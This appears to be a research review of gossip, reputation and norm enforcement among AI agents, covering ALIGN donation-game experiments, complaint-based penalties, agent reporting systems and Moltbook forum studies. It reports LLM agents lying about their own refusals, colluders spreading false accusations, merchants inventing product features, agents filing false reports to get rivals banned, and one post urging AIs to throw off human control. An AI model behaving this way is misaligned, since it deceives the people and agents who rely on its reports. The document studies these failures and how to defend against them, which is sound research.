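| Other agents | What the learner could change | Share of reference | Learned behaviour |
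|---|---|---|---|
| One generous agent, one defector | Gifts and signals | 99% | Both varied with the situation |
| The same, each agent giving to each other agent once | Gifts and signals | 80% | Gifts usually varied, signals constant |
| Two using stern judging | Gifts only | 62% | Gifts varied in 7 of 10 runs |
| Two using stern judging | Gifts and signals | 73% | Nearly constant giving |
| Two using simple standing | Gifts and signals | 93% | Constant giving |

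Always giving is a reasonable response to a population that follows simple standing. In Lin and colleagues' simulations of such populations, about 97% of reputations settle at good, so a learner seldom meets anyone it should refuse. The most cooperative ALIGN populations were also a weak test of norms for this reason.

The second row, in which each agent gave to every other agent only once per episode, comes closest to a market of strangers. The learner's signals became constant in all seven runs, although its gifts still varied with reputation in six. Lin and colleagues attribute the constant signals to the loss of repeated meetings, which had let a signal about a partner affect how that partner later treated the learner.

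Even the successful signals depended on the generous agent giving more when its own reputation was high, which let the learner make it more generous by praising it. Under the usual action rules, a donor looks only at the recipient's reputation, so praising the donor would not directly make it more generous.

The method also works in larger populations. In groups of 5 to 30 where about half the other agents were generous, the learner averaged between 1.90 and 2.32 per meeting. But in larger groups, each agent's reputation combines signals from more witnesses, so each witness has less influence on it.

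### Learning a norm without following it

An agent that maximises its payoff learns how a norm affects that payoff, and may exploit the norm. Lin and colleagues also tested a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and cheating a cooperator gives the cheater 5. Against two agents that used stern judging, the learner averaged 3.62 a round by sometimes cheating partners in good standing.

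In another test, the cooperative agent's generosity depended only on its own reputation, so the learner could keep receiving help without being generous. The learner earned 2.34 per meeting, more than the reference of 2.25. An agent that always gave the full amount could have earned at most (10 − 1 − 1)/4 = 2. The learner must have given less than a third of the maximum on average, although Lin and colleagues call this constant cooperation.

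The experiments also do not show that the learner adopted the population's assessment rule. Testing this would require seeing how the learner judged a refusal when its own reputation was bad, because the witness in this game is the agent that was refused. Lin and colleagues measured the learner's signals only with its reputation held at 0.5, midway between good and bad.

In all these tests, a single learner joined a population whose rules were already fixed. Lin and colleagues leave simultaneous learning by all agents outside the scope of the paper. They suggest that a learner could keep up with changing partners by regularly refitting its models, but did not test this. The experiments therefore show an agent learning to respond to an existing norm, but do not show a norm emerging.

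The formula suggests why emergence would be harder. If no agent responds to reputation yet, dx/ds is 0 and the gradient is −c. Each agent would learn to give less, unless some agents already rewarded a good reputation, as the fixed agents did in Anastassacos and colleagues' work.

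## False and self-serving gossip

When Lin and colleagues' learner gave to each partner only once, it ended up sending the same signal about everyone, which gave the audience no information but wasn't a lie. Gossip can go wrong in four ways. A witness can make an honest mistake, say nothing, or lie about the actor, and an actor that can describe its own acts can lie about itself.

An audience often can't tell a mistake from a lie. In one ALIGN run, Jack refused to help Luke, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Luke publicly thanked him for cooperating. In another, with Qwen3, Jack helped Kate, who announced that he had defected and advised others not to help him. Zhu and colleagues call both messages untruthful, but neither Luke nor Kate had an obvious motive to lie, and both may have misread their prompts. A penalty may deter lying but won't make a model read more accurately,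 so the right remedy depends on the cause.

### What a witness gains by lying

A witness that will never meet the actor again, as in the donation game, gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth. If finding out what happened takes any effort, as when a buyer has to test a product, the witness is better off skipping the test and making up a report.

Some of ALIGN's witnesses gave a reason to be honest anyway. One o4-mini agent said its praise supported a norm of generosity that would later benefit the agent itself. That is plausible among nine agents, but in a large population a single report hardly affects the norm.

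A witness with friends or rivals has more at stake. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, model a gossiper that tells a receiver about a target, after which the receiver and the target play a game once. The gossiper's payoff is

E_g = V_gr E_r + V_gt E_t,

where E_r and E_t are the payoffs of the receiver and the target, and V_gr and V_gt are the gossiper's stakes in them. A stake is positive for an ally, negative for a rival and zero for a stranger. Biologists call it fitness interdependence.

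In the version closest to the donation game, the receiver gives up c so that the target gains b if it believes the target is a cooperator. A gossiper with stake V_gt in the target and V_gr in the receiver does best to be honest about a cooperator if V_gt b > V_gr c, and about a defector if V_gr c > V_gt b. These conditions conflict, so no pair of stakes gives the gossiper a reason to be honest about both kinds of target. With b = 5 and c = 1, a gossiper with a stake of 0.1 in the target and none in the receiver gains 0.5 by calling the target a cooperator, whatever the target did. A rival with a stake of −0.1 in the target gains as much by calling it a defector. If both stakes are zero, the gossiper is indifferent.

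Gossip should be more honest when the receiver needs the truth. In a stag hunt, the receiver does best to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so a witness with a stake only in the receiver should be honest about both. A buyer choosing a seller is in a similar position, so it can trust a review from its own ally more than one from the seller's ally or rival. However, Wu and colleagues assume that receivers believe everything they hear and that gossipers have no reputation for honesty to protect, which makes lying more attractive than it might otherwise be.

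### Selective truth and competition

Gossip that leaves things out can do harm even if every report is true. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma, 2022) simulated agents that played a prisoner's dilemma and told each partner about the previous one. "Pro-social" agents always told the truth, and "pro-self" agents always said that the previous partner had defected. "Emotion-venting" agents reported defections truthfully but kept quiet about cooperation.

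With random pairing, agents cooperated about as much under pro-social gossip as they did when relying on their own experience. Pro-self gossip produced far less cooperation. Emotion-venting gossip fell in between, because listeners heard about defections but not about cooperation. When Testori and colleagues mixed agents that initially cooperated about 70% of the time with others that did so about 30% of the time, honest gossip helped only if the more cooperative agents were in the majority, because otherwise it mostly spread bad news.

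Letting agents choose their partners raised cooperation from 15–25% to 85–90%, a much larger effect than the type of gossip had. Testori and colleagues' agents could also meet the same partner again, so they could learn from direct experience without gossip. In a market of strangers, agents without gossip would know nothing about their partners, so even patchy gossip might help.

Testori and colleagues also review experiments with people. In one where participants had no reason to lie, 75% of messages were truthful, 7% were false, and the rest were unclear. In another, participants lied twice as often when competing, although most of the lies were exaggerations meant to help the listener.

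Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, tested two possible safeguards with 234 students in Budapest. In each round, students played a prisoner's dilemma with two partners. After the first five rounds, they could send happy, neutral or sad faces about other players and rate how much they trusted them. A student earned more if their average rating was higher than that of their five assigned rivals. Each point of difference was worth 20 forints in the high-competition sessions and 2 in the others.

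In the cross-checking condition, students could ask a second person about the same player. In the social-bonding condition, they could return gossip to its sender. Neither safeguard raised cooperation, which averaged 30.9% with cross-checking, 40.3% with bonding and 41.8% with neither. Only four sessions tested each condition, and students in a session influence one another, so the lower figure for cross-checking may be partly due to chance.

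Students gossiped more negatively about their rivals. Cross-checking removed this bias when competition was weak but not when it was strong. It also often produced conflicting reports, and students who could cross-check trusted others less, with an average rating of 37.5 out of 100 compared with 47.9 in the control condition. But cooperation was higher when competition was strong (43.7% compared with 31.7%), presumably because a good reputation was worth more. This seems to have also encouraged students to spoil other people's reputations.

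### How well ALIGN withstood bad actors

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN is robust to malicious agents and untruthful messages. In one test, they added an agent that always refused to help and never posted anything. The others helped it less and less as its victims' complaints accumulated. This shows that agents respond to warnings, but it is weak evidence about false gossip, since nobody needed to lie about this agent and it told no lies itself. Its silence also made it easier to punish. An ordinary defector may post a bad report about a donor that refuses it, but a donor that noticed this agent never reported anyone could refuse it without hurting its own reputation.

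In a second test, two colluding agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking gossip against their own experience. If no two agents meet twice, an agent can't use its experience of a partner to decide how to treat that partner, but it can still learn which witnesses lie. An agent that helped a colluder and then reads the colluder's claim that it refused knows not to trust the colluder's other reports.

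The ordinary agents could earn more than the colluders even if some of them lost a lot of help to false accusations, so that comparison is a weak test. The colluders were also easy to identify because they refused everyone, and each victim could report it. Zhu and colleagues did not test a more dangerous attacker that helps every time, builds up a clean record and lies only about its rivals.

In the third test, donors could post their own accounts of what they had done, alongside the recipients' messages. Honesty is the share of rounds in which the donor's account was true. The last column estimates how often donors admitted refusing, assuming they told the truth whenever they helped.

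| Model | Cooperation without self-reports | Cooperation with self-reports | Honesty | Refusals admitted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 56% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 66% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no refusals |
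| Qwen3-235B | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 36% |
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | about half |

Average cooperation fell from 86% to 58%. The honesty scores overstate the honesty of cooperative models, which had few refusals to lie about. GPT-4o Mini scored 91% but seems to have denied nearly all of its few refusals. LLaMA 4 Maverick's cooperation and honesty rates were both 15%, as they would be if it always claimed to have helped.

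One Qwen3 donor explained that it lied because it expected the recipient to report its refusal truthfully, and thought that later agents might not know which account to believe. Zhu and colleagues call such lies short-sighted because they lower the donor's long-term payoff. But once all the Qwen3 agents were refusing, no single agent could have gained by helping, so their low payoffs don't show that lying was a mistake for any one of them.

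Zhu and colleagues write that ALIGN "still promotes cooperation across most models" when donors can lie, which is true of five of the eight models. Of those five, only DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini fit the description "robust" well, and GPT-4o Mini cooperates under almost any conditions. Cooperation collapsed with LLaMA 4 Maverick, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3, falling by more than variation between runs would explain. These three also reacted strongly to other changes in their prompts, so the chance to lie may not fully explain the collapse, but an open market would still have to cope with such models.

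### Penalties based on complaints alone

Sometimes nobody can check a report. The proposal *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) considers a marketplace where language-model agents write product listings and the platform doesn't know whether the listings are true. In the paper's tests, merchants under competitive pressure invented 63% to 80% of the features they added, even when instructed to be honest. The platform sees only how many buyers complain, though some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

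Their mechanism, CARP, lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

s(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is a tolerated level of complaints and s sets the overall strength of the penalty. In the experiments, τ is 0.075, half as high again as the 5% of satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. An honest seller with a complaint rate of 5% therefore loses nothing. The factor with λ, about 3.6, makes penalties harsher for trusted sellers, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise such sellers less and so complain less often when misled. At a complaint rate of 17.5%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46s and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28s. Reputations recover gradually between penalties.

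Yang and colleagues compared CARP with other rules in simulated markets of 30 merchants, using four language models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under three standard rating methods and 91% under a flat penalty. CARP also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models.

The penalty protected buyers by reducing the sales of merchants with low ratings, but on its own it hardly changed what merchants wrote. They became more honest only when their software also included SPARC, a note that appears after a merchant's rating falls and suggests reconsidering its recent behaviour, without mentioning honesty. When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. A platform that can impose a penalty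 may not be able to add such a note to another company's agent.

CARP also assumes that false complaints are accidents. An honest seller with a 5% complaint rate is only 2.5 percentage points below the threshold, so a rival that arranged extra complaints from 3 in every 100 buyers would push it over. Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants to future work. The method also needs many complaints to average, so it could do little in the donation game, where each act has one witness and a lie from that witness would be the only evidence.

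### Reports that can get an agent banned

A platform that can inspect what agents did has more options. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt let agents report one another for breaking written rules. The simulations covered marketing on social media, competition between chatbots and fishing in a shared lake. In each run, half of the agents were "bad". Some had instructions to win aggressively or to abuse the reporting system. Others ran on a model that Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which had anything to do with reporting.

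Under the simplest mechanism, any report permanently removed the accused agent. The fine-tuned bad agents used false reports against competitors in the marketing and chatbot simulations, where good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, they reported mostly real violations. This fits Wu and colleagues' analysis, since a marketer gains when any rival disappears, but a fishing agent gains most from removing those that overfish. Agents instructed to win aggressively did not single out overfishers, and their reports removed most of the fishing population within three rounds.

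Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other mechanisms. The scores in the table measure how well each one removed violators while sparing agents that followed the rules. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns of scores are for fine-tuned bad agents, and the last gives the worst result across all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent.

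| Mechanism | Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Remove the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | Remove the accused if a checker confirms the report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | As above, but remove the reporter if the checker rejects it | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | Give reports weight by the reporter's record, and check once the total is high enough | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
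| EscRepVote | As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The checker is a small language model. Backfire did very well against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, because they filed so many false reports. But it also removed good agents for honest mistakes, or because the checker was wrong.

EscRepVote avoids this by reducing a false reporter's influence instead of removing it. A reporter with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reliability of

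(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2).

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, just enough for its report to trigger a check. One rejected report halves its reliability to 1/3, and the agent then needs six confirmed reports to get back to 2/3. After two rejected reports, it needs 18. Under RepVote, where every rejected report counts the same, an agent could file one false report for every two true ones indefinitely.

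These results depend on a checker that can see the accused agent's recent actions and compare them with written rules. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that tried to deceive the checker itself.

### The cost of a false accusation

How much a false report hurts an agent depends on the norm. Under the strategy in Zhu and colleagues' proof, one report of a refusal ends all future help. At γ = 0.99, an agent that has just helped can expect a future payoff of γ(b − γc)/(1 − γ²), or about 199. If the recipient falsely reports a refusal, this payoff drops to 0. Under simple standing or stern judging with public reputations, the same lie causes the agent to be refused help once, which lowers its payoff by 4.95, and the agent can restore its reputation the next time it helps someone.

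A banned agent never gets that chance. False reports can also be self-fulfilling. Wu and colleagues describe two cooperators who defect against each other because false reports have made them distrustful, which then seems to confirm their bad reputations. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a system like theirs could unfairly ostracise individuals.

### Checking an act and checking a judgement

Kate falsely claimed that Jack had defected, and a payment record could have disproved it. If she had written only that Jack behaved badly, that record would not have been enough to check her judgement. Jack might have helped a known defector, which is bad under stern judging but acceptable under simple standing. The audience would also need the recipient's record and the assessment rule Kate was using.

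This makes it safer to lie with a bare judgement than with a claim about what someone did. A witness can condemn a rival for refusing to cooperate with a defector, approve when a friend does the same, and claim to be sincere both times. The students in Samu and Takács's study could send only a face, so the receiver had no claim about an act to dispute. Ye and Steinhardt's checker had an easier task because all the agents had the same written rules.

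A report that includes the act, the recipient's standing and the judgement is easier to check than a judgement alone. The audience can verify the facts and compare reports to see whether the witness judges rivals more harshly than friends for the same conduct. But it takes several comparable cases to show this bias, and an unfairly judged agent might already have lost a good deal of help by then.

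### Evidence, replies and forgetting

Evidence is most useful in disputes over whether a transfer happened. If A helped B, A can produce a receipt, but B can't produce one for help that never arrived. So it would make sense to let B report a refusal without proof and let A refute the report by showing the receipt. Receipts are less useful in disputes over quality, because they can show that a reviewer was a real customer but not that the product was bad.

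None of these studies tests a right of reply directly. ALIGN's self-reports come closest, although donors posted them after every act, not in response to an accusation. Cooperation fell in six of the eight models, which suggests that replies without evidence may help the guilty at least as much as the innocent. A reply with a receipt attached would avoid this problem, and a platform could limit its checks to disputed cases.

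Letting old reports fade reduces the harm of a false one, but it also shortens the punishment for a true one. Suppose witnesses don't blame donors for refusing an agent in bad standing, and an agent loses help in n further turns as recipient for each bad report. If every refusal leads to a report, n = 1 is enough to deter cheating in the donation game, because an agent that refuses saves 1 and loses 4.95. If only one refusal in ten leads to a report that others believe, n has to be at least 3. A falsely accused agent then loses about 14.6, still far less than 199. So when witnesses report less reliably, reports have to last longer, and each false one does more harm.

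Forgetting old information won't help much if agents keep spreading new lies. Testori and colleagues' agents gave information 10% less weight with each round, so after seven rounds it counted for less than half as much, but pro-self gossip still reduced cooperation. Ye and Steinhardt suggest other measures that they have not yet tested. Mistakes would do less harm if agents were suspended temporarily instead of banned permanently. Small rewards for accurate reports would give witnesses a reason to take care, and requiring agents to review a randomly chosen peer from time to time would make it harder for them to stay silent.

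## Gossip in an online community of AI agents

ALIGN's recipients had to publish a message after every meeting, but outside an experiment an agent may never mention another agent. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) looked for gossip on Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit whose account holders are AI agents, and compared it with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board where people post.

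Moltbook opened in January 2026. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, a program that stays active on its owner's computer. At regular intervals, each agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and may comment or post as it works through the items.

Owners can also tell their agents what to post, and nobody knows how much of the gossip began that way. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones, since an agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, and 54.8% posted so irregularly that Li classed them as human-influenced. But irregular timing is weak evidence of human influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the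 100 most active persistent accounts also posted irregularly, which they attributed to scripts that post in rapid bursts.

### How much the agents gossip

Hua and colleagues define gossip as a positive or negative evaluation of a specific third party who is absent from the conversation. The writer and readers don't have to know the target personally. A post that calls an agent dishonest in the third person counts as gossip, even if it tags the agent's account and the agent may read it later, but telling the agent this directly in its own thread counts as confrontation.

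The researchers drew 1,500 random posts from each forum. The Moltbook posts came from its first seven weeks and excluded mostly automated channels. The PTT posts came from six busy boards and covered 2004 to 2024. The researchers chose PTT over Reddit because agents on a copy of Reddit might simply imitate Reddit users, but the choice meant comparing English with Mandarin.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged every post by the same rules in both languages, and two people checked 100 of its judgements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.74 with one person and 0.44 with the other, and the two people scored 0.53 with each other. This suggests that people also find it hard to decide what counts as gossip.

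| Share of posts containing gossip | PTT | Moltbook, all posts | Moltbook, without token posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets | 35.4% | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Without human celebrities | 13.8% | 2.3% | 5.3% |

The last column leaves out 860 posts in which agents issued a cryptocurrency-like token by publishing a line of code. None of these posts contained gossip, and they are hardly conversation, so 5.8% is the fairer figure.

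It is less clear whether to leave out celebrities. Leaving them out removes basketball players and politicians from the PTT count, but famous agents stay in the Moltbook count because they are also members of the forum. It lowers the gossip rate on PTT's basketball board from 47.9% to 1.4%, well below Moltbook's. With celebrities included, all six boards have more gossip than Moltbook, with a lowest rate of 13.6%. So the agents gossiped less than people did on these boards, but the size of the difference depends heavily on what one counts.

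### Whom they discuss and what evidence they cite

Only 37 of the sampled Moltbook posts contained gossip. About two thirds of these discussed other agents, and 22% discussed the writer's human operator. On PTT, 61% of the gossip was about celebrities and politicians.

To study what evidence agents and people used, Hua and colleagues added posts they had found by other means, including keyword searches. This gave them 133 cases of agents evaluating fellow agents and 423 of people evaluating partners, friends or colleagues. The agents quoted someone or cited a document, such as a screenshot or a log, in 36.8% of cases, compared with 8.7% for people. People more often relied on what they witnessed themselves (49.2%, compared with 17.3% for agents). Rumour with no named source made up at most 1% of cases on either forum.

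This difference may have little to do with whether the writer is an AI. All but 19 of the human cases came from a board about relationships, where the writer had usually witnessed what an ex did. Agents on a forum mostly know one another through text, which is easy to quote. The codes for evidence were also the least reliable in the study, with an agreement score of only 0.11 between the two human checkers.

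Hua and colleagues also did not check whether the attached documents were genuine or supported the accusations, and such evidence protects the target only if someone examines it.

### How others reply

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, coded up to 15 replies in each thread that opened with gossip. A reply could agree with the opening evaluation, challenge it, add something neutral or ask for more details. The table covers the 169 PTT threads and 61 Moltbook threads that had at least one relevant reply.

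| Share of threads | PTT | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| First reply agrees | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| First reply challenges | 26.0% | 6.6% |
| At least one reply challenges | 65.1% | 21.3% |
| Nobody challenges after the first agreement | 44.7% | 83.6% |
| The same, in threads with three or more relevant replies | 43.9% | 72.7% |

In one Moltbook thread, the opening post dismissed another agent's fluent explanations of itself as "evidence of accommodation". Fourteen replies agreed, most adding a new accusation, and one offered a neutral caveat. A PTT thread about insurance fraud also began with condemnation. But the fifth reply portrayed the fraudster as a public benefactor for raising the birth rate, and the argument continued through the last reply coded.

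Part of the gap comes from thread length. PTT threads had about 12 relevant replies and Moltbook threads about four. Eighteen of the 61 Moltbook threads had only one, so a single agreeing reply was enough for the thread to count as unchallenged. In threads with at least three relevant replies, the gap in unchallenged agreement narrows from 39 percentage points to 29. First replies are the cleanest comparison because every thread in the table has one, and there too people challenged about four times as often as agents did.

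The coding is a more serious problem. Two people recoded a sample of 80 replies and confirmed only 25% and 42% of the model's "challenge" labels on PTT, compared with 70% and 73% on Moltbook. The model's labels may therefore overstate how much people argue, although the PTT check covered just 12 such replies. After corrections for these errors, human threads were still 1.5 to 3.6 times as likely as Moltbook threads to contain a challenge. Hua and colleagues conclude that the difference between threads remains, but two of the three corrections they report with full margins of error are also compatible with no difference.

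Some of the agents probably also ran on Claude models, so the coder may miss the same things they do. Moltbook's newness is a less likely explanation, since the rate of challenges on PTT hardly changed between 2013 and 2023.

### What quick agreement could do

Suppose B posts that A cheated it, and 14 other agents agree. Only B saw what happened, but a reader that counts the agents making the claim might treat the thread as 15 separate reports. The agreement warns others quickly if B is right, but makes a false judgement look well supported if B is wrong. As in the models of consensus through gossip, a shared opinion can coordinate agents whether or not it is accurate. Hua and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their results don't show which case is more common.

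The agents might agree because they already share an assessment rule, or because they tend to endorse whatever they are replying to. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) favours the second explanation. It describes "sycophancy loops", in which replies validate a claim regardless of its truth. Its main example is a post urging AI systems to throw off human control, but one example can't show how often these loops occur. The agents can't only be imitating earlier replies, because agreement was already high in the first reply.

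An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by posting opposite verdicts on the same act in different threads. Agents that share a rule would endorse one verdict and challenge the other, but agents that defer to the poster would endorse both.

### Agreement in threads without agreement across the platform

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found little sign that Moltbook's agents influence one another. They analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the forum's launch to 8 February. Neither Li is Ning Li, who studied posting times.

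The researchers divided each agent's posts into successive groups of, for example, ten, and asked whether each group resembled the more popular posts in the previous group. The resemblance was no stronger than when they shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post also had no measurable effect on what an agent posted later. Finally, they published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one of those received valid recommendations, which did not agree with each other.

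These findings could hold even if every thread were unanimous. If ten threads unanimously praised A and ten unanimously condemned it, two replies from the same thread would always agree, but two replies from different threads would agree only about half the time. A platform-wide consensus would require agents to carry verdicts from one thread to the next.

Agents on Moltbook have few occasions to do so. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, and that replies went both ways in only 3.3% of the pairs in which one agent had replied to the other. They also say the agents have no persistent memory between sessions, although Li and colleagues list memory among Moltbook's features. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, an agent that copies an opinion keeps it and can pass it on, whereas a Moltbook agent that agrees with a post may not retain the opinion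 after the session.

However, Li and colleagues' tests would miss some kinds of influence. The tests compared the content and wording of posts, so an agent that had learned to excuse justified refusals but kept writing about the same topics would look unchanged. The lack of consensus on influential users is also based on very few replies, because 30 of the 45 questions went unanswered.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents respond to approval, because agents, particularly popular ones, made more of their posts after their most upvoted post than before it. This finding is about how much agents post rather than what they post, and it may also reflect timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts receiving any comment fell from 90% to 32% after a change to the checklist in early February. If upvotes became scarcer too, an agent's most upvoted post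 would tend to be an early one, with more posts after it than before.

### Complaints and corrections

Feng and colleagues also found agents objecting to a general kind of conduct, which shows more about a rule than a judgment of one agent does. When token posts flooded the forum, agents in communities devoted to other subjects wrote 886 posts about the flood, and 305 of those were complaints. Complaints also appeared in half of the communities that discussed the flood but had not been flooded themselves. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) also reports that risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies that enforced a norm.

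It is doubtful that such objections change anything. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit. Challenged authors returned to the exchange in 1.2% of cases on Moltbook and 40.9% on Reddit. Only about 22% of the Moltbook replies that the study's keyword search flagged as challenges were real ones, but correcting for this did not remove the gap.

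The agents may not have seen the objections. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the text of an objection, 40.9% of its answers contained signs of a correction, such as a clarification or an apology, compared with 7.8% without the text. An agent that has spread a false report might therefore correct it if its software showed it the objection.

Later studies also describe a forum with little open conflict. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, found that negative posts drew more replies than others, but that most of these replies were neutral. A calm reply can still endorse an accusation, so this doesn't contradict Hua and colleagues. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found less toxic language on Moltbook than in human discussions on Reddit. According to *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), Moltbook's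 communities became less distinct from one another over time, whereas one would expect them to become more distinct if each were developing its own norms.

### Whether the gossip has consequences

None of these studies measured whether agents treated the target of gossip differently afterwards. In ALIGN, an agent could lose 5 units in the next round because of a bad report. On Moltbook, agents can ignore the target or downvote it, but they hardly ever downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes on posts, compared with 3.2 million upvotes.

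Moltbook's own reputation score, karma, would not help agents identify unreliable members either. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) used a language model to rate three comments by each of 5,000 active agents for trustworthiness. The ratings barely correlated with karma (0.02), and median karma was 116 among highly rated agents and 117 among poorly rated ones.

Researchers could look for consequences of gossip in the existing records by comparing the replies and votes an agent received before and after others gossiped about it, using similar agents that nobody had discussed as a control. To test for norm alignment, they would have to follow the agents that joined in the criticism and see how they judged another agent for the same conduct in a different thread.
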